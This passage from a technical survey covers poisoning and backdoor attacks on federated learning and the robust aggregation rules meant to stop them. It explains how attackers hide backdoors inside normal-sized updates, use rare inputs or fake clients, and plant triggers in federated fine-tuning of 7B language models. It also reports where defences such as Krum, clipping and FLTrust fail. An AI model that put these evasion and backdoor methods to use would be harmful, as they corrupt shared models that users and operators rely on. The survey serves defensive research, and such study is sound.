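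One experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The attacker wanted cars with unusual features to be classified as birds. Another experiment trained a word predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 participating in each round, and the attacker wanted it to finish chosen sentences with chosen words. One hostile client in one round raised the backdoor's success to almost 100% without affecting normal accuracy, but the backdoor gradually faded as honest training continued. With repeated attacks on the word predictor, controlling 8 of 80,000 clients was enough for an average success of 50%. Attackers who only poisoned their training data needed at least 50 times as many clients to match that.

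Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that research on Byzantine clients had aimed to make training converge, which a backdoor attacker also wants. Krum even makes the attack easier. Because it doesn't average, the attacker can submit a backdoored model close to the current one without enlarging the update. In a test with 1,000 clients per round, Krum was very likely to choose such a model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients. The researchers accepted that the coordinate-wise median blocks enlarged updates, but it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

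### A backdoor within a fifth of a standard deviation

The small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* can also plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model with a penalty for moving away from the estimated honest mean, then limits every parameter to within $z\sigma$ of that mean. In the experiment, 12 of 51 clients were Byzantine and $z$ was only 0.2. The trigger was a bright 5 × 5 square in the corner of an image, and the attacker wanted the model to assign any image with this square to one class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in percent.

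| Rule | Accuracy on normal images | Triggered images given the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%. The fall of 4 to 8 points under the three robust rules might alert an operator who knew what accuracy to expect, but not one training a model for a new task.

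When Krum selects a Byzantine update here, its output is closer to the honest mean than a typical honest update, which is about $1\sigma$ away in each parameter. Krum has estimated the average well by the usual measure, yet the backdoor works 95% of the time. As before, averaging protected the model by diluting the shift, here to at most $0.2 \times 12/51 \approx 0.05\sigma$. But in another test on MNIST, with $z = 1$ and more weight on the backdoor, it worked every time despite averaging.

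### Limiting the size of updates

Norm clipping is a simple remedy for enlarged updates. The server chooses a limit $M$ and shortens any longer update to that length:

$$V_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{V_i}{\max(1,\ \|V_i\|/M)}.$$

This is one step of centred clipping with the reference point at zero.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, 2019) found that clipping largely stopped the known attacks. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. The attacker took part in every round, knew the clipping limit $M$ and trained a backdoored model to stay within it. Most honest updates had lengths below 2. With $M = 3$, the backdoor failed and normal accuracy hardly changed. With $M = 5$, it succeeded, but adding a little random noise to the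 aggregate made it less successful. One client among 30 can move the model by at most 0.1 per round when $M = 3$ and 0.17 when $M = 5$.

The remedy worked less well on other data. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the test in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, or to 16% with a tighter limit and noise. On Reddit comments, backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping with noise on their word predictor. Some backdoors still worked when 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were hostile, and settings strict enough to stop them greatly reduced normal accuracy.

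### Rare inputs

Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, so honest training worked against the backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded with backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely or never have. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10, and trained the model to label them as trucks. Another backdoor made a classifier label positive tweets about one Greek film director as negative.

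The attacker took part once every ten rounds and kept its model within a small distance of the shared one. When it tuned that distance carefully, its attack got past clipping, added noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. A weaker attacker who could only change its training data got past clipping and the geometric median, but on the plane task Krum and Multi-Krum usually stopped it.

These results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues, who had suggested that better attacks within the limit might exist. How well the attack works depends heavily on who holds the targeted inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labeled, the attack became weaker but remained fairly strong.

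They also proved a connection with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies them. Suppose alterations of size at most $\delta$ are enough to fool the model on $m$ chosen inputs. Then, for a network whose layers do not enlarge their inputs, there is a change to one layer's weights that fools it on the same inputs without altering them, and leaves its output on all the ordinary data unchanged. If $W$ and $W'$ are the old and new weights,

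$$\|W - W'\| \;\le\; \frac{\delta\sqrt m}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations. The proof writes one linear equation for each data point. Ordinary inputs must produce the same result as before, and each chosen input must produce the result that its altered version would have produced. These equations are sure to have a solution only if the layer has at least as many units as there are data points, which few networks have for a whole training set. The theorem therefore explains how a small change can carry a backdoor, but doesn't establish that every practical model is vulnerable.

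An operator also cannot count on finding the backdoor afterwards. Wang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

Defences that reject unfamiliar updates can also exclude the honest clients who would correct the backdoor. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates.

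Wang and colleagues knew the older research and describe ANTIDOTE as a robust-statistics defence against poisoning, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite the 2011 survey by members of the group behind ANTIDOTE. But the idea of a backdoor came to federated learning from work on centrally trained neural networks, not from research on anomaly detectors.

### Measurements since 2025

Early studies used such different conditions that their success rates are hard to compare. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested many attacks and defences under one protocol. In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 clients were hostile, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. The table shows the backdoor's success rate in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack period. In the one-round attack, all the hostile clients took part in a single round and enlarged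 their updates.

| Rule | Fixed pattern, one round | Fixed pattern, repeated | Rare inputs, repeated | Optimised trigger, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.4 | 58.2 | 46.6 | 100 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 23.3 | 81.0 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 32.5 | 100 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 46.8 | 100 |

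Clipping completely stopped the enlarged updates, as Sun and colleagues would have predicted, but did little against patient attackers who sent updates of ordinary size. The trimmed mean resisted the repeated pattern less well than averaging did, but it let the model recover sooner. Once the attack stopped, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 20 rounds with the trimmed mean, compared with 263 with averaging.

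Krum did well against the repeated pattern because the attackers did not try to get selected. The attack that Subramanian and colleagues designed for Krum removed most of this protection.

In the tests behind the last column, the attacker optimised the trigger against the shared model, and it already worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. An aggregation rule cannot prevent these early successes, because they come from adversarial examples that fool a cleanly trained model too.

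Some reported gains also came from using more attackers. Several papers had found that a backdoor is stronger when its trigger is split among hostile clients that each train on one piece. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) pointed out in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that these papers had compared several attackers with one. In 875 training runs, adding attackers raised success by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned. Models trained on pieces also responded to a single piece, so testing a defence only on the full trigger can miss working backdoors.

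### Back to detectors, and on to language models

Federated intrusion detection combines the two settings. In *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated industrial sites trained a detector that sorts network traffic into 15 classes. Two hostile sites added a trigger to half of their attack traffic and labelled that traffic normal. With averaging, the detector accepted all the triggered attacks, while its overall score fell only from 0.706 to 0.693. Clipping let 99% through and the trimmed mean 5%. Multi-Krum let through 40% on average, because it failed completely in five runs and hardly at all in the other five.

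The trimmed mean probably did so much better here than on images because the trigger used three features that otherwise carried little information. Honest sites should then have nearly identical updates for the weights on those features, so an attacker could change those weights only slightly without having the change trimmed. In an image network, by contrast, the same weights process every part of a picture. The trimmed mean also failed in Mitra and colleagues' study of aircraft engines. On their harder data, a backdoor worked 99.9% of the time with averaging, 92.6% with the median or trimmed mean, and 16.1% with Krum. However, Krum's prediction error was 27.3 flight cycles instead of 20.0.

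Clients can also fine-tune a language model together, usually by training a small set of added parameters. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of about 7 billion parameters and ten clients, up to four of them hostile. One attack on LLaMA2-7B was meant to produce negative answers when a trigger appeared. The backdoor worked 92% of the time with averaging, and 84% and 94% of the time with two existing filters, FLAME and FreqFed, respectively.

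FedGraph itself reduced this to zero. It links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction and discards those whose pattern of links is unusual. Hostile clients with a shared goal tended to send updates that were more alike than those of honest clients, which the divide-and-conquer defence also looks for. An attacker who knows this could try to make its clients' updates less alike. In the jailbreak tests, undefended models complied with harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it, so those attacks were not really backdoors.

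A backdoor doesn't require a hostile client. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed that ten honest clients had unknowingly collected poisoned text from public sources. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. An ordinary word such as "Firstly" could serve as the trigger. Krum and FreqFed kept the success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, but failed once most did. The average of the honest clients' updates then contains the backdoor, so a rule that estimated that average perfectly would still install it. Zhao and colleagues suggest cleaning the data on each client more thoroughly. Cretu and colleagues had also started by cleaning training data in their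 2008 work on anomaly detectors.

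## Rejecting updates by their effect on the model

The aggregation rules described so far compare each update with the others, so a hostile update that resembles honest ones can pass. A server with some test data of its own can instead check whether an update makes the model better or worse. This idea was already used in spam filtering.

### Training with and without one message

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. The attacker sent messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter counted ordinary words as signs of spam too. It became unusable when hostile messages made up 1% of its training data.

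Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the mail already received.
2. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. It compares the two filters' mistakes on the 50 test messages.
4. It repeats this for five random draws and rejects the new message if it adds too many mistakes on average.

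In a small first experiment, training on each hostile message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while training on an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these numbers rejected all the hostile messages and no ordinary spam.

RONI failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker tried to make the filter block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words likely to appear in it. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's decision changed on 60% of the targeted messages. RONI could not distinguish this spam from any other because the damage would show only on a message that had not yet arrived.

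### Keeping the points that fit

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, poisoned linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. One of their models predicted patients' doses of Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Poisoning 20% of the training data changed patients' predicted doses by a median of 139%. RONI didn't help, because each poisoned point did too little harm by itself for RONI to detect. In one test, the error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence.

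Their own defence, TRIM, looks for a set of points that one model fits well. Suppose the training set has $m$ clean points and $p = \alpha m$ poisoned ones. TRIM fits a model to $m$ points chosen at random, keeps the $m$ points that this model predicts best, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the error stops changing.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $L$ be the mean squared error of the best model on the clean data. If TRIM finds the best possible combination of $m$ points and a model, their mean squared error is at most $L$, because the clean points were one of the options. At least $(1-\alpha)m$ of the chosen points are clean, and their total squared error is at most $mL$. Their mean squared error is therefore at most

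$$\frac{L}{1-\alpha},$$

or $1.25L$ with one poisoned point for every five clean ones. The bound doesn't cover clean points that TRIM leaves out, and the procedure may stop before reaching the best combination. In the experiments, though, its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

TRIM requires the number of poisoned points as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) criticises the experiments for supplying this number, which a real defender would rarely have.

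TRIM still judges points partly by their position. If the model is a single number, a point's error is its squared distance from that number, so TRIM looks for the tightest group. It recovers the honest mean of 1.2 from 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100 and 100, but if the attacker replaces both 100s with 1.4, the tightest group of five has a mean of 1.34. TRIM did better in regression because the poisoned points had ordinary features but extreme values of the quantity to be predicted, which put them far from the fitted model.

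### From training points to client updates

Fang and colleagues designed optimised attacks that defeated Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. They then adapted RONI and TRIM to defend federated learning, and named both as their sources. This is the clearest documented case of borrowing from the older work on poisoning.

Fang and colleagues' server holds 100 test examples. For each client, it computes the new model with and without that client's update and compares the two on these examples. It then discards the $f$ updates that do the most harm and aggregates the rest. One version measures harm by the error rate, as RONI does. The other uses the loss, a continuous measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, an idea they credit to TRIM. Both versions are closer to RONI than to TRIM because they compare models with and without an update.

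The table shows test error in percent for a simple digit classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. The attackers saw only their own clients' data.

| Rule | No attack | Attack built for Krum | Attack built for trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 13 |
| Krum, rejection by error rate | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| Krum, rejection by loss | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 15 | 23 |
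| Trimmed mean, rejection by error rate | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Trimmed mean, rejection by loss | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Median, rejection by error rate | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Median, rejection by loss | 13 | 20 | 13 |

Rejecting updates by their effect on loss completely undid the attack built for the trimmed mean, but rejecting them by their effect on error rate barely helped. This is probably because an error rate measured on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point, and a single update seldom changes it that much.

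Neither version protected Krum. When the server discarded every update that either version flagged, the error was still 48%. A likely reason is that the attack on Krum uses nearly identical updates. If the server leaves out the one Krum would select, Krum selects another almost like it, so the measured harm of each is close to zero. Both versions also made some results worse by discarding honest updates.

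### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already proposed testing each update separately. They cite neither RONI nor TRIM, so they probably reached the idea independently. In each round, their server waits for the updates and then draws a few fresh examples, so that attackers cannot tailor their updates to them. If $\ell$ is the average loss on these examples, client $i$ gets the score

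$$s_i = \ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta - \gamma V_i) - \rho\,\|V_i\|^2.$$

The first two terms measure how much the loss falls if the server applies only this client's update. The last term penalises large updates, which can do more damage. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the others.

Because Zeno doesn't treat agreement as a sign of honesty, it doesn't need an honest majority. Xie and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires only one honest client, provided that $b \ge f$ and the server's examples come from the same distribution as the overall data. When clients have similar data, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

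$$\frac{2(b-f+1)(n-f)}{(n-b)^2}\,d\sigma^2,$$

plus a term that shrinks to zero as training continues. With 20 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this is a quarter of an honest update's variance $d\sigma^2$ if $b = 12$. If the server cautiously sets $b = 16$, the bound is 20 times as large.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 12 of 20 clients sending reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule that avoided a collapse, and it used just four examples per round. But these were easy attacks. With eight Byzantine clients, plain averaging also did well, because the reversed gradients were of ordinary size and only partly cancelled the honest ones. None of the attacks was designed to exploit Zeno's score.

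### FLTrust

Three of the four researchers who had adapted RONI and TRIM then helped to develop *FLTrust*, which uses the server's data differently. The server computes an update $V_0$ of its own from about 100 clean examples and compares every client's update with it:

1. It computes the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between $V_i$ and $V_0$, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.
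2. It gives the client the weight $\max(0, c_i)$, so updates that point away from $V_0$ count for nothing.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $V_0$.
4. It takes the weighted average.

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update | Weight | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Byzantine | (−100, 0) | 0 | – |
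| Byzantine | (30, −40) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The result is (0.75, −0.22), which points roughly the same way as the average of the honest updates, (4, 0). The plain average would be (−15.5, −10).

On CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 clients Byzantine, FLTrust's error was 18% to 20% under every attack, compared with 16% for averaging without an attack. The attack built for the trimmed mean and the median raised their errors to 72% and 75%. FLTrust's developers also designed an attack against it that used full knowledge of the honest updates and of $V_0$ to search for the most damaging updates. On all six datasets, FLTrust's error under this attack remained similar to that of averaging without an attack, even with 40% of clients Byzantine.

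The published search took only 100 random steps for each client, which is very few when the model has many parameters. A better search might find stronger attacks, and the search's designers accept that these may exist. For a large model, an update computed from 100 examples is noisy, so honest clients may have low cosines, say 0.1. Byzantine clients who know $V_0$ could craft updates with a cosine of 0.5 and still put most of each update's length into a harmful direction. If they made up a fifth of the clients, they would have 56% of the total weight.

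FLTrust's theorem allows any number of Byzantine clients, but its bound on the final error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_0}$, where $N_0$ is the number of examples on the server. This bound doesn't depend on the number of honest clients, so the theorem doesn't show that involving clients helps. It did help in the experiments, where an MNIST model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

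### Does the server have clean, representative data?

FLTrust depends on the server's examples resembling the users' data. *FLTrust* suggests asking employees to produce and label the 100 clean examples, which may be easy, but a technology company's employees may not write like the users of its phone keyboard. The table shows FLTrust's error in percent, under the attack its developers designed, as a growing share of the server's examples comes from one of the ten classes.

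| Dataset | 10% (balanced) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |

On CIFAR-10, a share of 80% ruined the model even without an attacker.

Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, tested FLTrust on photographs from wildlife cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. The attack built for the trimmed mean lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%. Their alternative gives each region its own clean dataset, runs FLTrust within the region and averages the results. Its accuracy fell only from 65% to 60%. Plain averaging was more accurate than both, with or without an attack. Short training runs and an attack that did not target averaging may partly explain this, but the result also shows that an unrepresentative reference can do more harm than the attackers.

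The regional version also requires more clean data. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among ten groups of MNIST clients instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 79%.

### Harm too small to measure

Testing each update on its own can miss damage that accumulates over many rounds. Suppose a Byzantine update raises the average loss by 0.0001, and its effect varies between test examples with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100 examples, the random error in the measured effect is 0.001, ten times the effect itself. The server would need 10,000 examples to reduce the error to the size of the effect. Over 1,000 rounds, such updates could raise the loss by 0.1.

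RONI had this problem with regression data. Zeno and the defenses from Fang and colleagues avoid the need for a threshold by rejecting a fixed number of the worst updates, but the server still has to rank the updates correctly.

More test data doesn't help the server detect a backdoor that affects only the attacker's chosen inputs. As with the spam aimed at one future message, the server's examples would have to include those inputs. FLTrust kept backdoor success rates to 3% or less, but the attackers in those tests multiplied their updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling removes that advantage. The tests did not include patient attackers who send backdoored updates of ordinary size.

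### Updates the server cannot see

All of these methods require the server to see individual updates, but a curious server may be able to reconstruct a client's training data from its update. Secure aggregation prevents this. In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. The server can no longer test or compare individual updates, and a Byzantine client can use its masks to hide an enormous update.

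Some systems let clients prove, without revealing their updates, that each update's length is within a set limit. This provides the check that norm clipping and centred clipping need, but it limits only length. Another approach is to sum updates securely within small groups and compare the sums. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023) point out in *ByzSecAgg* that smaller groups make a hostile update harder to hide but give clients less privacy.

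ByzSecAgg instead has the clients do the comparison:

1. Each client cuts its update into $K$ pieces and publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the values without revealing them.
2. It sends every other client an encoded share of the pieces. A limited number of colluding clients learn nothing from their shares, and the commitment exposes false ones.
3. The clients compute distances between the shares, from which the server recovers the distances between the real updates.
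4. The server uses these distances to choose which clients to keep.
5. The clients add up the shares of the chosen updates, and the server recovers only the sum.

The server learns the distances and the sum but no individual update. That is enough for Multi-Krum, but not for Zeno or FLTrust.

Suppose there are 100 clients and a million parameters, and the system must withstand ten Byzantine clients, ten colluding snoopers and ten dropouts. Under Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues' formulas, $K$ can be 25, and each client then sends about 8 million numbers per round, compared with 100 million in an earlier protocol, BREA, and one million in ordinary federated learning. The commitments total 11,300 numbers, compared with a billion in BREA. Every client must still communicate with every other, so the protocol suits a few hospitals better than thousands of phones.

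*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) supports more rules by using several servers and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Arithmetic is relatively fast under this encryption, but sorting and comparing are very slow. The servers therefore multiply the encrypted values by a secret, positive random number, jointly decrypt the results and compare those. The multiplication preserves the order of the values but also their ratios, so the servers may learn more than the order.

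The system can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and clients can verify that the servers applied the rule correctly. Kasyap and colleagues report that it runs up to 10 times as fast as ELSA and up to 100 times as fast as Prio, two earlier systems that also divide trust among servers. Updates stay private as long as at least one server does not collude with the others. Several hospitals could meet this condition by running one server each, but phone users would have to trust whoever the service provider chose to run the servers.

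## How many hostile clients real systems face

In most of the experiments described so far, between 10% and 50% of the clients were hostile. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 10% of them would be 100 million phones. If no attacker can control that many, simple defences may be enough.

### An estimate for phones

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, and two Google researchers argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that the shares of hostile clients usually assumed are unrealistically high. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only feed false data to an app, and at 0.01% for one who takes over devices and sends crafted updates. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

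Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is mainly about cost. At about $25 per phone, compromising 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and compromising 10% would cost $2.5 billion. The attacker must also break each phone's protections, avoid anti-malware services and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who managed this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. They think an insider at the app's maker is more likely to reach a double-digit share, but such a person could probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

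They tested these shares on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 and shopping records (Purchase). Some attackers trained on large amounts of wrongly labelled data. Others trained the model to make more mistakes, then scaled the resulting update to get past the aggregation rule. The table shows percent accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients (per round) | No attack | 0.1% use false data | 0.01% send crafted updates |
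|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but several details weaken this conclusion. A loss of ten points is large, and they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a real service. Their paper is also inconsistent, since its detailed results show FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for false data and 2 for crafted updates. With 1,000 clients, 0.01% is a tenth of one client, so the CIFAR-10 figure cannot describe a fixed group of attackers. They also record the highest accuracy reached during training, which hides damage done near the end.

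One enormous update is enough to ruin an average, but averaging held up because the server rarely picked a hostile client. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and each round uses 50, at least one hostile client takes part in about one round in 200. With 6,500 clients per round, the target for Google's keyboard models, that would rise to 48% of rounds.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Models protected by norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean lost at most one point at the realistic shares of hostile clients, and in most settings less than one point even when 1% of clients were hostile. In a test of slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending crafted updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing and clipping lost less than 5 points. Clipping also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which would have to compare more than 20 million pairs of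 updates in a round of 6,500 clients. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also prevented most of the damage from false labels.

These tests covered only attacks on overall accuracy. Backdoors can need far fewer hostile clients. The 2018 word-predictor experiment used 8 among 80,000, or 0.01%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, use a higher range of 1% to 10%, but they think most experiments exaggerate the danger. Many fix the number of hostile clients in every round. If a server instead draws 10 of 100 clients at random, about 70 of the 100 must be hostile for at least four to appear in almost every round. When Chen and colleagues drew clients at random and gave them varied data, computing power and connections, attacks became less stable and their success depended more on the dataset.

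### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already keeps out fake accounts. Cao and Gong (2022) challenge that assumption in *MPAF*. An attacker doesn't need to take over real phones if free software can imitate them, and one computer can run several imitations at once.

Fake clients have no real data, so the attack uses only the shared model that the server sends out. The attacker picks a useless model $\theta'$, for example one with random parameters, and in round $t$ every fake client sends

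$$\lambda(\theta' - \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a large number, by default a million. (Here the server adds the aggregate to the model.) Because every fake client pulls towards the same $\theta'$ in every round, the small shifts that survive a robust rule add up.

Cao and Gong added fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones. With plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to make the model no better than random guessing. On the shopping records, 100 fake clients lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%, even though the server knew how many there were. In two simpler attacks, 100 fake clients sent random vectors or reversed the model's last change, which lowered the accuracy by at most 4%.

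The trimmed mean fails here although it removes every extreme value. If 100 fake clients send very high values for a parameter, the server drops those values and the 100 lowest honest ones. For normally distributed updates, the average of the remaining 900 is about $0.2\sigma$ too high. Clipping the updates before trimming didn't solve the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was at most 68% with any clipping limit, compared with 85% without an attack.

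The two papers disagree mainly about who can join. Cao and Gong don't give a price for a fake client or consider checks that an app is running on a genuine phone. Mouri and colleagues point out that such checks may expose fake clients. Their attack, XFED, uses real phones instead, but controlling 20% of a system of a million phones would still mean infecting 200,000.

The number of imitation phones an attacker needs also grows with the number of users. Adding 10% to an app with 10,000 users takes 1,000 imitation phones, which is plausible for one determined person, but for an app with a billion users it takes 100 million. The estimate of 0.01% is most convincing for the largest services with strict device checks, and much less convincing for a small app that accepts any connection.

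### Hospitals, firms and open membership

When the clients are a few hospitals or banks, an attack may be unlikely, but even one hostile client would be a large share of the total, such as 10% in a group of ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted updates impractical in this setting, because an outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there, while a dishonest member would risk legal action. They tested only false data from the organisations' own customers or patients. With 50 organisations, such data had almost no effect under plain averaging, whether the hostile people were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations.

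Contracts do not prevent accidents, however. A hospital with a faulty data pipeline can send bad updates for weeks. An operator may reasonably want protection against one such member, although robust rules can reduce accuracy when there are few clients and their data differ.

A training run that anyone can join over the internet, such as a volunteer effort to train a language model, has no contracts or phone checks. One person can join under many names, so the price of phones is a poor basis for estimating the share of hostile participants. The resources needed to take part limit an attacker, and these are greater if each participant must do a lot of computing.

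If the training data for such a run are public, the server may be able to catch cheating by repeating some of the work. If it rechecks a random 1% of updates, a participant who cheats in 300 rounds has a 95% chance of being caught. The check works only if the calculations give nearly the same result on different hardware, and it deters little if an expelled participant can return under a new name.

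### An anomaly detector trained by its clients

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, studied a federated anomaly detector at the security company F-Secure for the EU-funded project SHERPA. Unlike most papers on aggregation rules, their report cites both ANTIDOTE and Krum.

The detector records which programs start which other programs. Each client counts how often program $A$ started program $B$, and the server adds up the counts. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, each pair gets the score

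$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)},$$

where $P(A,B)$ is the share of all launches in which $A$ started $B$, $P(A)$ is the share in which $A$ started anything, and $P(B)$ is the share in which anything started $B$. A low score means that the pair is rarer than one would expect from how often each program appears. The detector sorts scores into ten categories, from 1 for ordinary launches to 10 for the most anomalous.

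The attacker wants a malicious launch to look ordinary. A hostile client can report that launch many times, or report many unrelated rare launches, so that the target no longer stands out. Marchal and colleagues tried both on data from 3,149 clients. Their five target pairs started in category 6 or 7, and only one to five honest clients had reported each. The table shows the categories after hostile clients reported the target launch many times.

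| Rule | 1 hostile client | 5 hostile clients | 10 hostile clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 1 for four pairs, 5 for the other | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, largest 10% dropped | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | – |
| Trimmed mean, largest 50% dropped | 4 or 5 | 1 for four pairs, 4 for the other | 1 |

Ten hostile clients can control the median for a rare pair, even though they are only 0.3% of the total, far below the breakdown point of a median over all clients. The server can estimate a pair's count only from the clients that report it, so if three honest clients and five hostile ones report a pair, the hostile ones have a majority. Counting every other client as a zero would block the attack, but it would also make the median zero for nearly every pair, since most pairs appear on fewer than ten clients. An attack on something few honest clients see, such as a backdoor on rare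 inputs, can therefore succeed even when hostile clients are a small share of the total.

Reporting unrelated rare launches usually moved the target to category 4, even with only one hostile client, and none of the robust rules reliably prevented this. When only one client reports a pair, the median is that client's value.

The robust rules also damaged the detector when nobody attacked. The median changed a pair's category by 0.92 on average, and the stricter trimmed mean by 1.13. A few pairs moved by as many as five categories, enough to help an attacker by making a very rare launch look ordinary.

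Marchal and colleagues had more success with a second anomaly detector that checks the clients. It describes each client by 18 numbers, which measure how much of its activity falls into each of the nine rarer categories and how much of that comes from a single pair. It fits an ellipse-shaped boundary around the data of normal clients and discards any client outside it. With 18 numbers per client and 18,291 examples to learn from, the defender has many points in few dimensions, as in classical robust statistics.

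This method caught every poisoned client in nearly all the tests, and 49 of 50 in the worst case. Auror, the clustering defence from 2016, caught as few as 7 of 50 and flagged more than 500 honest clients. In a three-month trial with over 40,000 clients a day, the new method discarded 0.05% to 0.2% of them. Of 20 machines it flagged repeatedly, five were servers, two were undergoing security tests and one was malfunctioning.

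The trial used a more permissive setting than the tests with several hostile clients, which wrongly flagged about 6% of honest clients. In an earlier, smaller test, the permissive setting still caught 99.5% of poisoned clients. None of the attackers tried to keep their 18 numbers within the normal range.

### What the software offers

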